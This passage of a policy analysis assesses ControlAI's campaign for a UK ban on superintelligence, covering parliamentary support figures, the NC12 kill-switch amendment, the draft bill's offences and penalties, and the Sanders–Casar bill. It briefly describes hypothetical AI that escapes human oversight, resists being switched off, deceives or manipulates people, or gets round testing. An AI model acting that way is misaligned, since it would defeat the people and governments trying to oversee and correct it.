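lgonza also rates ControlAI's request as "high" commitment, a level the essay illustrates with publicly backing specific legislation. The campaign statement names no legislation. The essay makes another doubtful comparison when it says that ControlAI reached 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, against 6.8 per cent of councillors for the Palestine campaign. The 8.9 per cent is 125 out of about 1,400, which is roughly the size of the Commons and Lords together, so the calculation seems to include supporters from the devolved legislatures but not the legislatures themselves. For Westminster alone the figure is about 6.6 per cent.

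According to lgonza, about 48.5 per cent of politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign. The rate excludes people who signed without a meeting, which is reasonable for measuring what meetings achieve, but meetings can't account for the whole list. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings. Even if each had been with a different non-supporter, that rate would yield about 78 signatures, so some 47 supporters probably signed by another route. lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

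The rate is also weak evidence of how persuadable the average MP is. According to the post signed Andrea, ControlAI began by contacting all UK lawmakers. Those who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who ignored the email, so a donor who pays for twice as many briefings shouldn't expect half of the additional MPs to sign.

### The shutdown amendment

Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, known as NC12, was the campaign's first attempt to change the law. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked with him on it. NC12 would have allowed the government to give a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer network and that the result posed a catastrophic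 risk. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise for emergencies.

ControlAI's claim that NC12 could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law is generous. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) mentions superintelligent AI only in a list of dangers that ministers would have to cover in a report every six months. It describes AI systems that can escape human oversight and upend international stability, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'", so other systems could fit the description too.

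NC12 also would not have stopped anyone from building superintelligence. Fairfax had told the Lords in January that superintelligent machines "simply would not allow us to pull the plug out", and if ControlAI's account of the danger is correct, he may well be right. The power would be more useful against weaker systems. NC12 still made sense as a political step. Eight of its eleven co-sponsors are on ControlAI's list of supporters, so some people who had signed a general statement were willing to back a specific clause.

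The Commons reached the amendment, NC12, on 16 June 2026. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that MPs discussed it in a group with more than a dozen other proposals. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments that went to a vote, and NC12 was not one of them. The bill then passed its final Commons stage without it. NC12 would probably have lost a vote, because the government defeated all three amendments that went to one. One of these, a Liberal Democrat proposal for a digital sovereignty strategy, had support from other parties and still lost by 255 votes to 77.

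### The ban bill and the September letter

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule on 8 September 2026 (UK Parliament, *What's on*, 2026). According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, he told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

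The government had rejected the bill before he spoke. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers did not consider a ban the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. That is a small opening for ControlAI, though by then ministers had many reasons besides its campaign to worry about AI.

The letter to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, followed three days later. Its signatories asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter is much better evidence of support for a ban than the campaign statement is. If all 70 or so signatories had already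 been supporters of the campaign, they would make up about three-quarters of the 93 supporters it had at Westminster in May. The true share is somewhat lower, because at least one signatory, Floella Benjamin, is not on ControlAI's list. Even so, many people who had signed a mild statement seem to have agreed to a stronger one when ControlAI's allies presented it, which is how the plan is supposed to work.

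Stan gives 13 November as the date for the bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles. It is unclear whether MPs debated it that day. Having many supporters would not have guaranteed a debate. Zero Hour is supported by almost twice as many parliamentarians as ControlAI, but its Climate and Nature Bill stalled in 2025 when MPs shouted "Object", according to a Westminster Brief transcript. The ban bill has still worked reasonably well as publicity.

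The campaign has not yet obtained even the milder measure in its statement. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when peers asked about AI legislation in July, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" intended to help Britain seize the opportunities of AI.

### Backbench support and access to ministers

The Big Ask campaign led to the Climate Change Act 2008. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and the government included a Climate Change Bill in its programme 18 months after the campaign's launch. A binding national climate law was new at the time, so being new doesn't by itself prevent a proposal from becoming law. But most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem, and the government took over the bill. Burnham's government, by contrast, rejected the superintelligence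 ban about 21 months after ControlAI started recruiting, and by May ControlAI's UK subscribers had sent only a little over 10,000 emails.

ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, while the AI industry concentrates on ministers. lgonza went through official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other pro-AI groups, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, all non-industry groups combined had 28, and ControlAI had none. Ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies, and the disclosures leave out MPs' own meetings, where ControlAI is strongest. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office before Burnham took over.

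Around 46 MPs make up 7 per cent of the Commons, too few to force a government with a solid majority to act. They can keep raising the subject, and some may become ministers, which would help ControlAI more than another 50 signatures. García Martínez builds relationships with individual MPs, which could give the campaign allies in government, but so far this has not won a minister's support for the ban.

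### Canada, Germany and the United States

By May 2026, a single ControlAI employee in Canada had met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Andrea says the group's work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, at which Miotti, Leahy and several outside experts testified. ControlAI has since begun campaigning in Canada for a prohibition. Its work in Germany, also with one employee, is at an earlier stage. Andrea reports briefings there but no hearings or legislation.

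In the US, ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and staff. Most were evidently with staff, since lgonza counts only 18 members briefed by May. ControlAI has also helped constituents send more than 195,000 messages supporting a prohibition.

A bill to ban superintelligence has reached Congress, but there is little reason to credit ControlAI with it. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September with endorsements from employees of leading AI companies. The bill would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. ControlAI says it is working with legislators abroad on similar bans, but it doesn't claim a part in this bill in its account of its US work.

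Pinsent Masons thought the bill unlikely to get far against the Trump administration and a Republican majority in Congress. Sanders was also thinking about elections, and *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." Candidates talking about a ban may spread the idea faster than private briefings can, but ControlAI presents itself as strictly non-partisan and will need Republican votes to pass any ban into law.

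## What the proposed ban would prohibit

ControlAI's published draft of a UK ban, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make it a crime to develop or run superintelligence. It would also restrict what its drafters see as steps towards superintelligence. These restrictions would affect many more people because they apply to much weaker AI. The bill has 42 sections and makes the Home Secretary responsible for enforcing them.

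The bill Sobel introduced seems close to this draft. Pinsent Masons quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which differs from the draft's by one word ("capability" for "capabilities"). It also describes similar offences and the same duty to seek a global ban. Other clauses may have changed. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) is dated 7 September, the day before Sobel's speech, and ControlAI could have revised its draft by then.

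### Superintelligence as a threat to the state

Section 3 of the draft defines an AI system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage the UK's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. ControlAI usually defines superintelligence by comparison with the combined intelligence of humanity, but a court would struggle to measure that. The draft defines an "AI system" as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, so the law would not cover most conventional software.

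This fits Sobel's description of superintelligence in the Commons as "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool. It also means a company can't avoid the ban by arguing that its system is well behaved, since only the system's capabilities matter.

A system could meet this definition without being more intelligent than anyone. A specialised hacking program might qualify if it could cripple the power grid and the police could not stop it. When ControlAI promoted the shutdown amendment, it described superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security". Section 3 does not require autonomy, so it might include a weapon under the full control of a hostile state. Criminals also circumvent the police every day, so the definition's scope would depend heavily on what a court regarded as serious damage to national security.

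### The three kinds of precursor

By the time an AI can defeat the army, it is too late to prosecute its developer. The draft therefore also covers precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and accelerants.

Resources are measurable inputs essential to building superintelligence. The only one the draft names is compute, meaning the capacity of chips designed or set up mainly for AI. The draft would require monitoring of compute but would not ration it. The Home Secretary would designate major providers, which would have to record who uses their chips, how much and, as far as they know, for what purpose. Every provider, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law.

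Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four:

- **Cyberattack:** gaining unauthorised access to computer systems.
- **Manipulation:** persuading or deceiving people into actions that would foreseeably cause serious harm.
- **Acquiring money:** obtaining or directing enough money, credit or business activity to pay for services, staff or other resources.
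- **Dangerous technology:** designing, making or procuring things like chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, or vehicles and robots that can injure people.

An AI has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently", with no meaningful human direction.

Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely. The draft names only one, automated AI research, in which AI systems with "material autonomy" do much of the work of improving AI. A system has material autonomy if it shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

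None of these precursor rules would take effect until the Home Secretary made regulations. The draft requires the regulations but sets no deadline for them, so a reluctant minister could delay a large part of the ban. It does set a deadline of six months for setting up a whistle-blowing scheme.

### Intentional and reckless offences

Section 7 would make it an offence to intentionally develop superintelligence or "facilitate" its development. The draft applies "facilitate" to any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, and to automated AI research. Someone who deliberately made a model better at hacking would therefore commit the main offence, even if the model was nowhere near threatening the state. It would be no defence that the developer hoped to do good, followed a voluntary safety code or was mainly researching something else.

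A developer who had no such aim could still be guilty of recklessness. The prosecution would have to prove that there was a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence, and that the developer either failed to consider this risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. Section 8 makes the risk much easier to prove, because the court must presume a substantial risk if the work materially improved a precursor skill.

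The remaining test is whether the developer behaved reasonably. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data and not rewarding a model for precursor skills. Ignoring a relevant precaution would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. The court would also consider any extra precautions, but not those designed to manage superintelligence once it exists, so a company could not defend itself by citing its research on controlling superintelligence.

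Separate offences cover intentionally deploying or operating superintelligence and intentionally automating AI research.

### Penalties

The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £50 billion, that is up to £5 billion. If the offence continues, the court can add up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily turnover for each further day. For the same company, this could reach about £6.8 million a day, or £2.5 billion over a full year. The £18 million alternative is harsher on small firms, because a start-up with a turnover of £1 million could face a fine 18 times that size.

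After a conviction for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, the court would also have to confiscate the models, data, code and hardware involved and normally order them destroyed.

These penalties could reach quite junior staff. Anyone who takes part in a company's offence is guilty of it too, though the court must consider their seniority when sentencing. To use the draft's special defence for individuals, an engineer would have to show that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who had suspicions but kept working would probably fail that test. The draft does promise immunity to whistle-blowers who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. It also promises a scheme to encourage people to report accidents.

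### Inspections and emergency directions

Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and require a company to let them test its AI. The draft does not require them to get a warrant. They could also stop the company from watching the tests or keeping the results, presumably so that it could not train its next model to pass.

The Home Secretary could suspend an activity if he or she reasonably believed that someone was breaking the law or was likely to, and that continuing the activity might contribute to superintelligence. Even without any wrongdoing, if a system's precursor skill had reached or was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction ordering the developer or operator to stop using the system for up to six months. Renewing the direction would require a review and a statement to Parliament, and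 disobeying it could lead to two years in prison.

This power may be the most useful in the draft, since it would work against AI that is dangerous but not yet superintelligent. It also has better safeguards than the main offences, because the Home Secretary must consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. But the draft creates no right of appeal, so a company that disputed the danger would have to seek judicial review.

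### The territorial limit and the duty to seek a treaty

The offences apply only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work takes place in the UK, so work done wholly abroad would remain legal. The word "organisational" could matter a lot for Google DeepMind, because a project run by managers and researchers in London on American computers might well count as work in the UK.

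The draft relies on diplomacy to restrict development in other countries. The Home Secretary would have to seek a treaty banning superintelligence and restricting its precursors, and convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting in each half of the year. The government would also need plans, including for the armed forces, in case another country developed superintelligence first. A court could check whether the meetings took place, but no law can guarantee that other governments will agree.

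### Four test cases

The draft targets businesses such as a UK laboratory that lets AI agents design its training runs. If the agents choose the experiments and start the next run without a person approving each important stage, the laboratory is automating AI research and its staff risk life imprisonment. The laboratory isn't automating research if a researcher approves every stage, so ordinary coding assistants that follow a human design are fairly safe. But approval can become a formality. The draft rules out "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines skills, but it doesn't repeat those words for automated research, so a laboratory might stay within the law even if the employee approving the plans barely understands them.

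Automated research is already speeding up AI development. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian American magazine Reason, cites METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. This supports ControlAI's decision to target automated research, but the estimate doesn't measure how often the AI worked without human approval, which is what would matter in court.

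The ban would be more awkward for a security firm that trains a model to find software flaws. A model that only lists suspected flaws can't break into anything, so it may not have the cyberattack skill. But the firm may want the model to prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it, and a model that can do this to a client's software can probably do it to a stranger's. Having an employee supervise the model would not exempt it, because the test is whether it could act independently. Training a better version would then be a deliberate offence, despite its defensive purpose. ControlAI could reply that the Hugging Face attack also began with agents taking a cybersecurity test. Still, British companies would give up a tool for defence that attackers abroad could keep improving.

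The drafting works worst for autonomous trading systems. An adaptive program that trades without human direction controls financial assets and may easily make enough to pay for services. On a plain reading, it has the skill of acquiring money, even if it can only trade shares. An investment firm could keep using the program, but its programmers could face life imprisonment for deliberately making it materially better. The drafters presumably had in mind an AI that earns money to buy its own computers, and they could have limited the definition to systems able to spend the money on their own aims.

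A model trained wholly abroad would be legal to use in Britain unless it met the definition of superintelligence in section 3. A British firm could therefore buy a hacking model from California that it would be a crime to develop in London. But the firm would break the law if it retrained the model in Britain to make it better at hacking. The Home Secretary could direct a British business to stop using a dangerous foreign model. If a foreign company ran superintelligence on its own servers and British customers used it over the internet, it is doubtful that enough of the work would take place in the UK for the company to commit an offence.

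### The Sanders–Casar definitions

Unlike the British draft, the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, compares AI with people. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A harmless AI that outperforms people at most tasks could therefore be superintelligent under the American bill but legal under the British draft. A hacking program that could overwhelm the British authorities but not humanity might be banned under the British draft but not covered by the American bill.

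The American wording has also changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an earlier summary of Sanders and Casar's proposal, included systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's chatbots might already meet that much lower threshold, depending on which humans they have to match. Both versions set a lower threshold than ControlAI's usual definition.

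The American bill would pause the development of advanced AI until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules for it. A summary Stan cites puts the pause's threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. The British draft has no such threshold, so the same rules would apply to a student and to Google. A threshold is much easier to enforce, but it would cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones.

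Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in the US, and companies what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

### Whether the bans reach AI already in use

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the American bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor characteristics". One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Sanders and Casar themselves said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the ban would cover leading companies' current models.

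Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of medical breakthroughs. The bill would spare many specialised systems, but Schlangen's objection is about the leading general models. Sanders and Casar could consistently reply that they mean to stop those models because they are already dangerous, but the bill would then be much more than a ban on a future technology. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised them for taking superintelligence seriously, declined to endorse the bill and called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports.

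The objection is only partly right about the British draft, which doesn't ban possessing or using a system just because it has a precursor skill. A British office could keep a chatbot that was good at hacking, unless the chatbot met the definition in section 3 or the Home Secretary issued an emergency direction.

Developing the next chatbot would be much riskier. A model that gets better at programming will often get better at hacking too, and a material improvement in hacking triggers the presumption of substantial risk in section 8. The developer could still argue it had acted reasonably and taken every precaution. But the required precautions include identifying and managing other abilities that are likely to carry over into precursor skills, so the drafters evidently anticipated this problem. In practice, the British draft could nearly freeze the development of general-purpose AI in the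 UK while people kept using existing models.

### Vagueness, proportionality and specialised AI

The draft addresses some of the vagueness by leaving the details to regulations. These could specify which tests and thresholds count as evidence that a precursor skill has materially improved, and the Home Secretary could update them as the science changes. This is sensible because the technology is moving so fast that a fixed list of tests in the law itself would soon be out of date.

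Vague wording works less well for a crime that carries a life sentence. Under the draft, an improvement is material if an expert would consider it a "meaningful increase". That definition is vague, and it applies only to the section on precautions. Sections 7 and 8, which create the main offence, don't define the term. The draft also contains plain mistakes. For example, the provision that sets the fine for ignoring precautions cites a subsection on the Home Secretary's own reviews instead of the one that creates the offence. A parliamentary committee could fix that quickly, but it would need much longer to decide how much improvement should be criminal.

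The safeguards on proportionality also do not limit the offence of deliberately improving a precursor skill. Before prescribing precautions, the Home Secretary must publish the threats those precautions address and explain why they go no further than necessary. The burden on each developer must also match the risk. Prosecutors could decline to charge a trading firm with the offence, but the firm's lawyers would be unlikely to let it rely on that.

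Sobel says the ban would leave room for useful AI. In the Commons he spoke of "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", according to Pinsent Masons. His LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had called for a law that "redirects AI companies away from developing uncontrollable superintelligence". Much specialised AI, such as a system that reads medical scans, would be unaffected. But the draft does not exempt specialised systems, and even a highly specialised one can have a precursor skill. For example, a model that designs medicines might also be able to design poisons.

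A good exemption would be hard to write. If the draft covered only systems that combined several precursor skills, it would spare the trading program but also allow a model whose only skill was designing biological weapons. Treating the four skills differently would make more sense. A model that can design such weapons is dangerous by itself, while one that can make money is worrying mainly if it can also hack, manipulate people or do AI research.
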